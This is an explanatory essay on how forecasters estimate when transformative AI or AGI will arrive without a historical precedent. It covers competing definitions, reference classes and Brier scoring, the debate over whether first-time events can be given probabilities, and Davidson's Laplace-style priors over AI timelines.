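# Forecasting transformative AI without a historical precedent

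## What is being forecast, and what record is missing

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasting it means estimating whether and when it will arrive, and which capabilities will come before it. Officials, investors and heads of AI laboratories plan around these estimates, although the published dates range from the next few years to the next century.

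Most forecasting starts with counting past cases. An insurer estimating how likely a new customer is to crash looks at thousands of earlier drivers, narrows them down to people of the same age in the same city with the same kind of car, and counts their accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer chooses, which insurers can tolerate. Transformative AI has never arrived, so there are no past cases to count. To judge what forecasters use instead, a reader first needs to know exactly what they are trying to date.

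### Four targets

The original definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that was deciding what to fund. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough version and a detailed one. In the rough version, AI brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Any of three developments would satisfy the detailed version:

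- AI systems could do, without help, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

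An AI system could be transformative without matching people at every task. One that could only read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough.

People still use the term loosely. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers mean a change like the one electricity or the internal combustion engine brought, and others mean the far larger one Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy eventually published a separate note to stress how large a change it meant. Even the larger meaning is hard to apply. The world economy grew much more in the eighty years after 1940 than in the eighty years after 1760, so someone applying it strictly could argue that computers already qualify. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the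 research organisation RAND, that modellers therefore often substitute something they can measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, regardless of its effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains, but they don't specify how much "most" is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much tighter definition. The institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with top records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at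 least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The other two targets come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Older surveys used the same name for a less demanding target, a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, and some reviews still quote that definition. The fourth target, full automation of labour, is the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both targets.

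A forecast date means little unless the reader knows which of these it refers to. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said 2050. Part of that gap comes from who answered, but Metaculus also uses its own four-part definition of AGI, which Sarma and colleagues consider a lower bar than many common definitions. The 2050 figure is the median date if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or very roughly 40%.

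Grace and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they put their two questions to randomly chosen groups from one pool of 2,778 researchers. The answers gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend as a considered forecast. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but one of their guesses is that some respondents took full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines. This misreading is easy to make, and the review by Sarma and colleagues, which language models drafted and RAND's researchers checked, also describes the full-automation date as requiring economic deployment.

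### Capability, deployment and effect

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Sarma and colleagues use this example to distinguish three events that people conflate when they talk about "AGI arriving". The first is the existence of a capability, which begins when some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when firms and households widely use products and routines that include the capability. The third is the effect on society, which begins when productivity, employment, national security or the balance between states measurably shifts.

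The gaps between these events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though the number of users is weak evidence of how much their work has changed. Sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment, which no earlier technology could do. But law, security or commercial strategy could lead a developer to keep a system in-house long after it works.

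The four targets are at different points along this path. HLMI and full automation of labour are capabilities, so both count even if nobody uses the machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be on sale at a tolerable price, which takes it part of the way to deployment. Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI is an effect on society, but one branch of his detailed definition depends only on what AI systems are *capable* of doing. Two people who cite him can therefore be forecasting events decades apart.

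### How forecasters count and keep score

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. If 50 of 1,000 comparable drivers crashed last year, the base rate is 5%. A forecaster who starts from that figure is taking the outside view, while one who reasons from the particulars, such as a driver's eyesight and route to work, is taking the inside view. Good forecasters usually do both. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a founder who says her startup will be the next Google. Almost no startups become anything like Google, so the starting probability is tiny, and the founder has to show what makes hers different from all the others whose founders said the same.

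Choosing a reference class is difficult. When Greece seemed about to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever done so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, observed that a forecaster could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each class has its own base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, with car accidents slightly more unique than coin tosses and geopolitical events much more so. They place human extinction caused by AI at the far end of this range and argue that no probability for it should guide policy. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found that different ways of choosing and combining reference classes gave starting probabilities of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Forecasting the arrival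 of transformative AI is a different question, but finding a base rate for it also requires choosing a reference class.

Once events have happened or failed to happen, forecasters can check their probabilities. Calibration is the match between the two: of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 80%, about 80% happen. The Brier score measures accuracy question by question. It takes the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over N questions:

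Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen. She is perfectly calibrated. Each of the eight adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the other two adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25. One who said 95% every time would score about 0.18, because the larger penalties on the two misses outweigh the smaller penalties on the eight hits. One who could distinguish the eight from the other two beforehand would score close to 0, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events will happen.

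All this arithmetic requires a series of questions with known answers. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Taken as exactly 10%, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.81 if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and 0.01 if it does not. Neither result would show whether 10% was the right probability, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

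### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast in the strict sense has a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules agreed beforehand for deciding whether the prediction came true. "A 50% chance of AGI by 2040" is incomplete until somebody says who will judge and by what test. The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this by asking whether more than half of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists. That makes the question answerable, but the forecasters are now predicting a panel's opinion, which may lag behind the technology or run ahead of it.

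A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold, and it need not come with a probability. Sarma and colleagues discuss *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It runs from the AI systems of its day through automated AI research to very rapid gains in capability. A scenario can make a chain of causes clear, which a single number cannot, but it can also seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 33%.

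Writers can combine the two forms by putting a probability on each step, or by making conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another occurs. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because an official can't learn from a bare probability whether a policy would change it. They also want governments to treat forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war, as plausible and serious enough to prepare for before anyone agrees on the odds.

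Combined expert forecasts can be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030 and asked its panelists what share of the panel would later pick each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. This is an expected share of the panel, which can differ from the probability of rapid progress. A person who felt certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would also answer 23%, while giving "rapid" almost no chance of being the majority's choice. The institute's report at first gave the figure as a plain probability, but the institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement.

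### Which records exist

Forecasts of AI range from more evidence-based to more speculative, but every method here adds assumptions to its data. Extending a trend means assuming that it will continue. A survey average is useful only if researchers who are good at building AI are also good at predicting it. Some more speculative models assume that a computer with the processing power of a human brain could match what the brain does. Estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has demonstrated a link between it and AGI. Grace and colleagues say that no established method exists and that forecasters have to combine several noisy ones. Karnofsky (2021), in *AI Timelines*, wrote that no field of experts was devoted to the question. Several organisations now work on parts of it, but Sarma and colleagues still call the whole forecasting apparatus immature.

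Transformative AI has not yet arrived, and no forecast of its arrival has been resolved, so forecasters have no direct base rate and no way to tell who is well calibrated about it. They do have records of many steps on the way. Researchers have years of scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), and companies report their revenue. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans.

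Forecasts about those steps can be scored within months, so forecasters can build a track record on them. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December. But no record shows how these steps relate to the final event. Nobody knows what task length, benchmark score or revenue would amount to transformative AI, or whether any of them would.

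Forecasters try to make up for the lack of a historical precedent with six kinds of evidence. They draw base rates from other long efforts that had not yet succeeded and from how long people have worked on AI. Earlier technologies, such as electricity, give some idea of how quickly a major invention spreads and how large its effects are. Trend extrapolation continues a measured series, such as computing power or task length, at its past rate. Some researchers model how much computing power AGI would take, or how much faster research would go once AI did part of the work. Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets collect the judgement of people who know the field or have forecast other things well. Scenario writers describe a sequence of events in enough detail for others to compare it with what happens.

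## Whether a first-time event can be given a probability

Forecasters can check their accuracy on the steps towards transformative AI but not on its arrival, so it is fair to ask whether a probability for the arrival means anything. The most detailed argument against such numbers is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The paper is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction rather than when transformative AI will arrive, and only part of its argument applies to arrival dates.

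### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them an explanation of where it came from, and that only the forecaster can provide one. They don't object to researchers or companies estimating the risk for their own purposes. They argue that a forecaster could convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction.

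Induction means estimating a probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does. It works to the extent that the next case will have the same causes as the past ones. People have tried extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on the questions in doubt, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people and whether people would lose control of it.

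Deduction, which means working out a probability from a reliable model, can succeed even for an event nobody has seen. One example is an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to much larger ones. Researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Together these give a rate for such a catastrophe. The method works because small and large impacts obey the same physics, but AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, for which no comparable theory exists.

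Unlike an asteroid's path, AI progress may also be affected by forecasts of it. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up the progress they predict. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a related difficulty. An astronomer can state the risk from asteroids if nobody acts, but AI exists only because people build it, so nobody can say what its risk would be without human action.

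That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A forecaster who can't explain such a number can still ask people to trust it because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why this doesn't work for extinction:

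- Skill may not transfer. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it on the strength of the elections.
- Extinction is presumably a rare kind of event, and a record on everyday events says little about how well someone estimates tiny probabilities.
- The answer comes too late to be of use, or there is nobody left to check it.

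They concede that the delay may be possible to overcome. Researchers have rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, and on some topics, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this produced forecasts as good as ordinary scoring did. This method doesn't help with the other two problems.

Skeptics also suspect that the published probabilities are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules add to the suspicion, because some give an infinite penalty to anyone who called an event impossible if it then happens. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster's best answer can be near the top of her range without being an exaggeration. If she thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million,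 her best answer under the usual rules is the average, about 0.5%, which is also her probability for the event.

### The reference class problem

The problem with induction is much older than AI. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a standard example about a rodeo. Of all the people there, 99% got in without paying, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which group is used to estimate it. The traditional advice is to use the narrowest group with reliable data, but the narrowest group that fits Alfred contains nobody else.

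The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem affects not only the view that probability is a frequency but also the other main interpretations, including the view that it is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that 30% is merely how confident she feels. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling the number a degree of belief leaves open which facts ought to determine it.

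Yet insurers face this problem with every customer and stay in business. Roth and Tolbert explain that having many cases makes the problem manageable. Suppose two models often make different predictions about which hospital patients will need readmission. The hospital can group the patients for whom the predictions differ and count how many return. At least one model will turn out to be wrong about that group, and the hospital can correct it. With thousands of patients, two models can't both fit the evidence and still differ widely. For a single patient, the choice of group remains arbitrary. Forecasting AGI's arrival resembles the single-patient case, while forecasting a long list of AI milestones is closer to the hospital's.

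Philip Tetlock is more optimistic that such events can be given probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor report that he treats the Soviet Union's collapse and the Arab Spring as members of broader classes of events, as he does Greece and the eurozone. This argument is stronger for the arrival of transformative AI than for extinction, because people have tried to build difficult technologies before and some of them succeeded. But the broader classes give a forecaster a range of starting points and no rule for choosing among them.

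The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the odds, either from the symmetry of a die or from statistics. A champagne maker, for example, knows roughly what share of bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike one another to group, such as most important business decisions. The arrival of transformative AI is uncertain in this sense. Knight noted that people in business constantly make estimates under uncertainty, and also judge how far to trust them. But a forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by some date isn't backed by statistics in the way that a 30% rate of burst bottles would be. Planners therefore often look for measures that would work tolerably well across many scenarios, so that their plans depend less on the estimate.

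### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor support their point about track records with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F, the better forecaster, had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

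They answer that it takes about a hundred million under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. (The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.) They conclude that nobody could detect a systematic exaggeration of small risks from a track record.

These figures are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. Most of the gap between their scores is then luck, since one of them may have drawn easier questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out constant factors, which would raise the figures to about two billion and two trillion. But a forecasting tournament can give everyone the same questions. F and G then give the same answer and get the same score on every question with a true probability above 1%. Luck on those questions no longer contributes to the gap, and their scores differ on only about one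 question in a hundred.

The calculation for the same questions is short. Write p for the true probability and ε for G's floor of 0.01. On a question where p is below ε, F's lead over G under the logarithmic score is

- ln(p/ε) if the event happens, which is negative because F gave it the lower probability;
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)), or roughly ε − p, if it doesn't happen.

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which the two agree, F's lead is about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of the lead is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected total lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation. The number of questions N is therefore

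N ≈ 1.645² × variance / (mean lead)² ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

Under the Brier score the mean lead is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, so N ≈ 2.7 × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000. The bell-curve approximation makes the figures for both scores a little too low, because the result depends on a handful of rare events. Correcting for this raises them to nearly 140,000 and about 100,000. N is therefore roughly 100,000 under either score, which is a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score and a ten-millionth of their figure for the Brier score.

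Even 100,000 overstates the difficulty, because almost all of those questions are useless for the comparison. Among 140,000 questions, about 1,400 have true probabilities below 1%. If G's 1% were right for all of them, about 14 of the events would happen, but on average only 7 do. A judge could learn just as much from those 1,400 questions alone. Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If each event really had a 1% chance, there would be only about a one-in-twenty chance that none happened.

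The conclusion about extinction still holds, but for a different reason. Nobody has hundreds of settled questions that resemble human extinction, and a forecaster who is good at estimating small probabilities for, say, bank failures may be poor at estimating this one. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) acknowledge in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions about events that experts had judged to be between 10% and 90% likely. They expect the benefit of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events get rarer, but say that neither they nor their critics know how quickly, because nobody had tested it.

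Timeline forecasts mostly fall inside that range. Metaculus's 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and the expert panel's rough 40% by 2050 are ordinary probabilities, in which errors show up after relatively few questions. Suppose F gives each event in a set a 30% chance, G gives each a 50% chance, and 30% is correct. F will score higher if fewer than about 40% of the events happen, which has about a 95% chance of occurring with 60 questions.

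The figure of 60 holds only if the questions are independent, but the answers to questions about AI tend to be correlated. One surprisingly good model can settle a dozen of them at once, so a fair test needs more questions, spread over several years. Some timeline forecasts also involve very low probabilities. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 may put the chance of it arriving within the next year at 1% or at 0.1%, and a short track record won't show which estimate is better, though an official deciding whether to prepare immediately would need to know.

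### What carries over to arrival dates

The objection to induction is weaker for transformative AI than for human extinction, because the broader reference classes are closer comparisons for AI than extinct animals are for humans. The objection to deduction applies almost fully, because no rule linking computing power to capability is as well established as the physics of asteroid impacts. A model also can't supply the probability that it is wrong, so every modeller has to estimate that by judgement.

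The objection to track records changes most, because Narayanan and Kapoor exempt AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, from it. They accept success in predicting past milestones as evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well. Bias also becomes easier to find. They observe that election forecasters who always leaned towards incumbents would be exposed within a few elections. The same should hold for researchers who always expect AI to advance faster than it does.

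Sarma and colleagues warn that a person could be well calibrated on milestones, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on a particular exam by a particular year, and badly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. Precise definitions can make this worse by replacing the event of interest with a narrower one. Metaculus has a question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, and when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters had together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but the question depends on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought passing those exams was too poor a guide to the wider world to matter for policy.

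How much justification a forecast needs also depends on its use. Narayanan and Kapoor require less for forecasts that support less burdensome precautions, such as preparing for economic disruption. A government that restricted AI development because AGI seemed close would owe people the same explanation as one that restricted it because of extinction risk.

### Doing without numbers

Defenders of forecasting unprecedented events reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only in words. Words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different readers. On 28 January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", which could mean anything from 5% to 60%. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success doesn't show that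 the forecasters were well calibrated, but anyone could see how their view was changing and hold them to it afterwards. People can already follow changes in a forecast of AGI by 2040, but they can hold the forecaster to account in the near term only if the forecaster also commits to some earlier milestones.

Not knowing how likely an event is also gives us a reason not to dismiss it confidently. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, and then say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. In another comment under their essay, a reader asks how they can know that. They defend their position by arguing that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom, and say they would examine a low estimate just as closely if someone used it to justify restrictions. That may be a sound principle of government, but it isn't evidence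 that the risk is small.

Tetlock and colleagues make a similar argument against critics who prefer precaution to probability. Anyone can invent a catastrophe story about a new technology, and people have done so for genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Deciding which stories deserve a response requires judging how likely they are, even if nobody writes that judgement down. Tetlock and colleagues separate the forecaster's job of telling real threats from false alarms from the policymaker's job of deciding how many false alarms to accept. In their illustration, when both groups catch half of the real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of the harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. The illustration assumes events of middling probability, so it suits questions about AI milestones better than questions about extinction. An official who makes no plans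 for AGI before 2035 because nobody can forecast it is still treating the chance as low.

### Splitting the event into steps

If milestones are easier to forecast than the final event, a forecaster can split the event into steps and use whatever historical record exists for each. In one route to transformative AI, developers obtain much more computing power, their systems keep improving as a result, the systems become able to do most valuable work, and firms adopt them widely.

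Some of these steps have good records. Sarma and colleagues rate the trends in computing power and investment as robust signals of resources and of what the industry believes, but not of capability. They put less trust in scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it, because a change in design or training methods could break them. Adoption has many precedents, but the time it took ranges from decades for electricity to months for ChatGPT.

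No machine has yet gone from measured improvement to doing most valuable work. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires. No earlier technology has taken over most of the research that improves it, either, so history can't show how fast progress would be after that.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster gives 90% to continued growth in computing power, 80% to continued improvement if that happens, and 80% to wide adoption once the systems are capable enough. She has no idea how likely the unprecedented step is and would accept anything from 10% to 90%. Multiplying the four gives an overall chance of between 6% and 52%. The range is wide because of the unprecedented step, so splitting the forecast lets a second forecaster who accepts the other three estimates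 focus on that one. The product covers only this route. AI might also become general without much more computing power, and a full estimate would have to add the chance of that.

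## Base rates from long efforts that have not yet succeeded

Forecasters who don't know how likely an unprecedented step is can still count how long people have been trying to take it. Most accounts date AI research to 1956, when the field took shape at Dartmouth College, and human-level AI has been one of its central aims ever since. If people had tried and failed for three thousand years, they would probably fail for another ten. After seventy years of trying, the outlook for the next ten is less obvious. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn a run of failures into a probability. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, adapts his method to AGI, which it defines as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

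### Laplace's rule

Laplace's own example was estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow when all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. This avoids the problem with simply dividing sunrises by days, which gives an absurd 100% even if you have watched for only three days.

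For AGI, each trial is a year of research. Write p for the unknown chance that a year's work produces AGI. If p were known, the chance of N failures in a row would be (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over all the equally likely values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

The chance of n failures in a row is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m failures is 1/(n + m + 1). Once n trials have failed, the chance that the next m fail as well is the second figure divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Subtracting from 1 gives Laplace's rule:

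P(success within m more trials) = m/(n + m + 1)

The years 1956 through 2026 count as 71 yearly trials, assuming that 2026 ends without AGI. For the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the rule gives 10/(71 + 10 + 1) = 10/82, or about 12%. Davidson made the same calculation at the end of 2020 for the sixteen years through 2036 and got 20%.

Tom Davidson's "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines" applies Laplace's rule of succession to AI research, counting each year since 1956 as a failed trial, and gets a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson doesn't believe this figure, because the same rule gives implausibly high chances for the field's early years. Before any trial has taken place, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten years. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. The early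 figures also depend on how finely the forecaster divides time. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

The length of a trial matters less as failures accumulate. Monthly trials still give a probability of about 12% (120/973) for 2027 to 2036. But a forecaster who started out far too optimistic remains too optimistic even after 71 failures.

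### Starting from a lower chance

Laplace's rule gives the same results as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then counting. Davidson keeps the imaginary success but adds many more imaginary failures. If he wants the first trial to have a chance of 1/a, he adds a − 1 of them. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(a + n). Multiplying together the chances that each of the next m trials fails gives

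(a+n−1)/(a+n) × (a+n)/(a+n+1) × … × (a+n+m−2)/(a+n+m−1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so

P(success within m more trials) = m/(a + n + m − 1)

Setting a = 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice is a = 300, which gives a probability of 10/380, or about 2.6%, that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2036. The median wait under this formula is a − 1 trials, so with a = 300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI even odds of arriving by about 2254.

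The seventy years of failure did little to produce that 2.6%, because the chance for a ten-year period was already only 3.2% before any research had taken place. With a = 1000, the 71 failures reduce it from 0.99% to 0.93%, whereas with Laplace's rule they reduce it from 91% to 12%. A long record of failure should greatly lower the estimate of someone who thought AGI would be easy, but barely change the estimate of someone who always thought it would take centuries. Davidson concludes that people who put the chance very low "because we've been trying for ages" are giving the wrong reason. An estimate that low has to come from an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard.

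The number of imaginary successes, which need not be one, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first trial had a 1/100 chance of success and fifty trials then fail. With one imaginary success, the chance for the next trial drops to 1/150. With a tenth of a success it drops to 1/600, and with ten it drops only to 1/105. Davidson thinks 1/600 is an overreaction, because fifty failures are not surprising when each trial had a 1/100 chance. He prefers values between a half and one. If the first trial had a 1/300 chance, varying the number within that range changes his estimate for 2036 by less than a percentage point.

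### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The calculation depends most on the choice of *a*, which raises the reference class problem again. Davidson uses four reference classes and calls all of his arguments from them fairly weak.

Davidson considers the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven that succeeded, and they took a median of 75 years. Without correction, this gives a = 76 and a 6.4% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036. But the list contains only successes, and projects that are still failing have no completion time. To allow for this, he assumes that such a field has a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/300 and raises the median from 75 years to 299. This correction is a guess about how many failures are missing from the list. An optimist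 who assumed a 50% chance within fifty years would get 1/50. Davidson finds it hard to defend anything below 1/3000, which implies only about a 3% chance in a century.

Mathematics is the class with the best data. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures take to resolve and found that an unsolved one has roughly a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. Davidson gives this class the least weight because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

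Davidson also considers technologies that transformed work and society. He assumes that two such transformations have happened and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one of the things that could cause another, so its annual chance should be below 1/130. Two cases make a very small sample, and Davidson allows that there may have been no past developments as large as AGI.

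Davidson uses his last reference class to check the others. In 2020, scientists were trying to build several potentially transformative technologies besides AGI. If there were ten and the method gave each a high chance of success, it would predict a revolution every few years. Davidson expects fewer than one revolution in two decades, which limits the first-trial probability to about 1/100. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and says others' figures could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more.

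Reference classes that have less in common produce much larger disagreements, which is why the extinction estimates in Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. One of his classes is the arrival of a much more intelligent species, for which he measures the share of other species that died out. This share ranges from zero to 67%, depending on which animals he counts. Another class is recognised threats to humanity, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, where the highest figure is 0.056%. The averages for these two classes differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Estimates within a class also depend on the method of averaging. For the intelligent species, a weighted arithmetic mean gives 6.7%, while a weighted geometric mean, which extreme values raise less, gives 0.5%.

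A third class consists of earlier inventions that seemed threatening. None of them caused human extinction, so they are another run of trials without the event. Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that starts with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. After k inventions that didn't cause extinction, the chance that the next one will is 0.5/(k + 1). A list of seven inventions gives about 6% and a list of eighty gives about 0.6%, roughly the two ends of his results for this class. The estimated risk can therefore change tenfold depending on what counts as a separate threatening invention.

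Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that collecting them at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. Among those he collected, humanity's effect on other animals gives the most reason to worry. This helps explain why people disagree, but it doesn't establish which estimate to use.

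Davidson's reference classes give estimates that differ less because the classes all concern how long discoveries take or how often they happen. His outer limits of 1/3000 and 1/50 still give probabilities from 0.3% to 7.7% for 2027 to 2036.

### Start dates and units

The year in which the count begins is also open to argument. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a computer with the processing power of a human brain, as his colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated it. He also considers 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. Applying his formula to the years 2027 to 2036 gives these chances of AGI:

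| Count starts in | First-trial probability 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 2000 | 26% | 7.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The start date greatly affects an optimist's estimate but barely changes a sceptic's, again because a sceptic learns little from failures. Counting every year since 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would reduce the chance to about 0.1% at a = 300. Davidson also weights each year by its technological progress, since a year in the Bronze Age contributed much less to technology than a year does now. With this weighting, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to only 139 modern years, and the chance at a = 300 is 1.9%.

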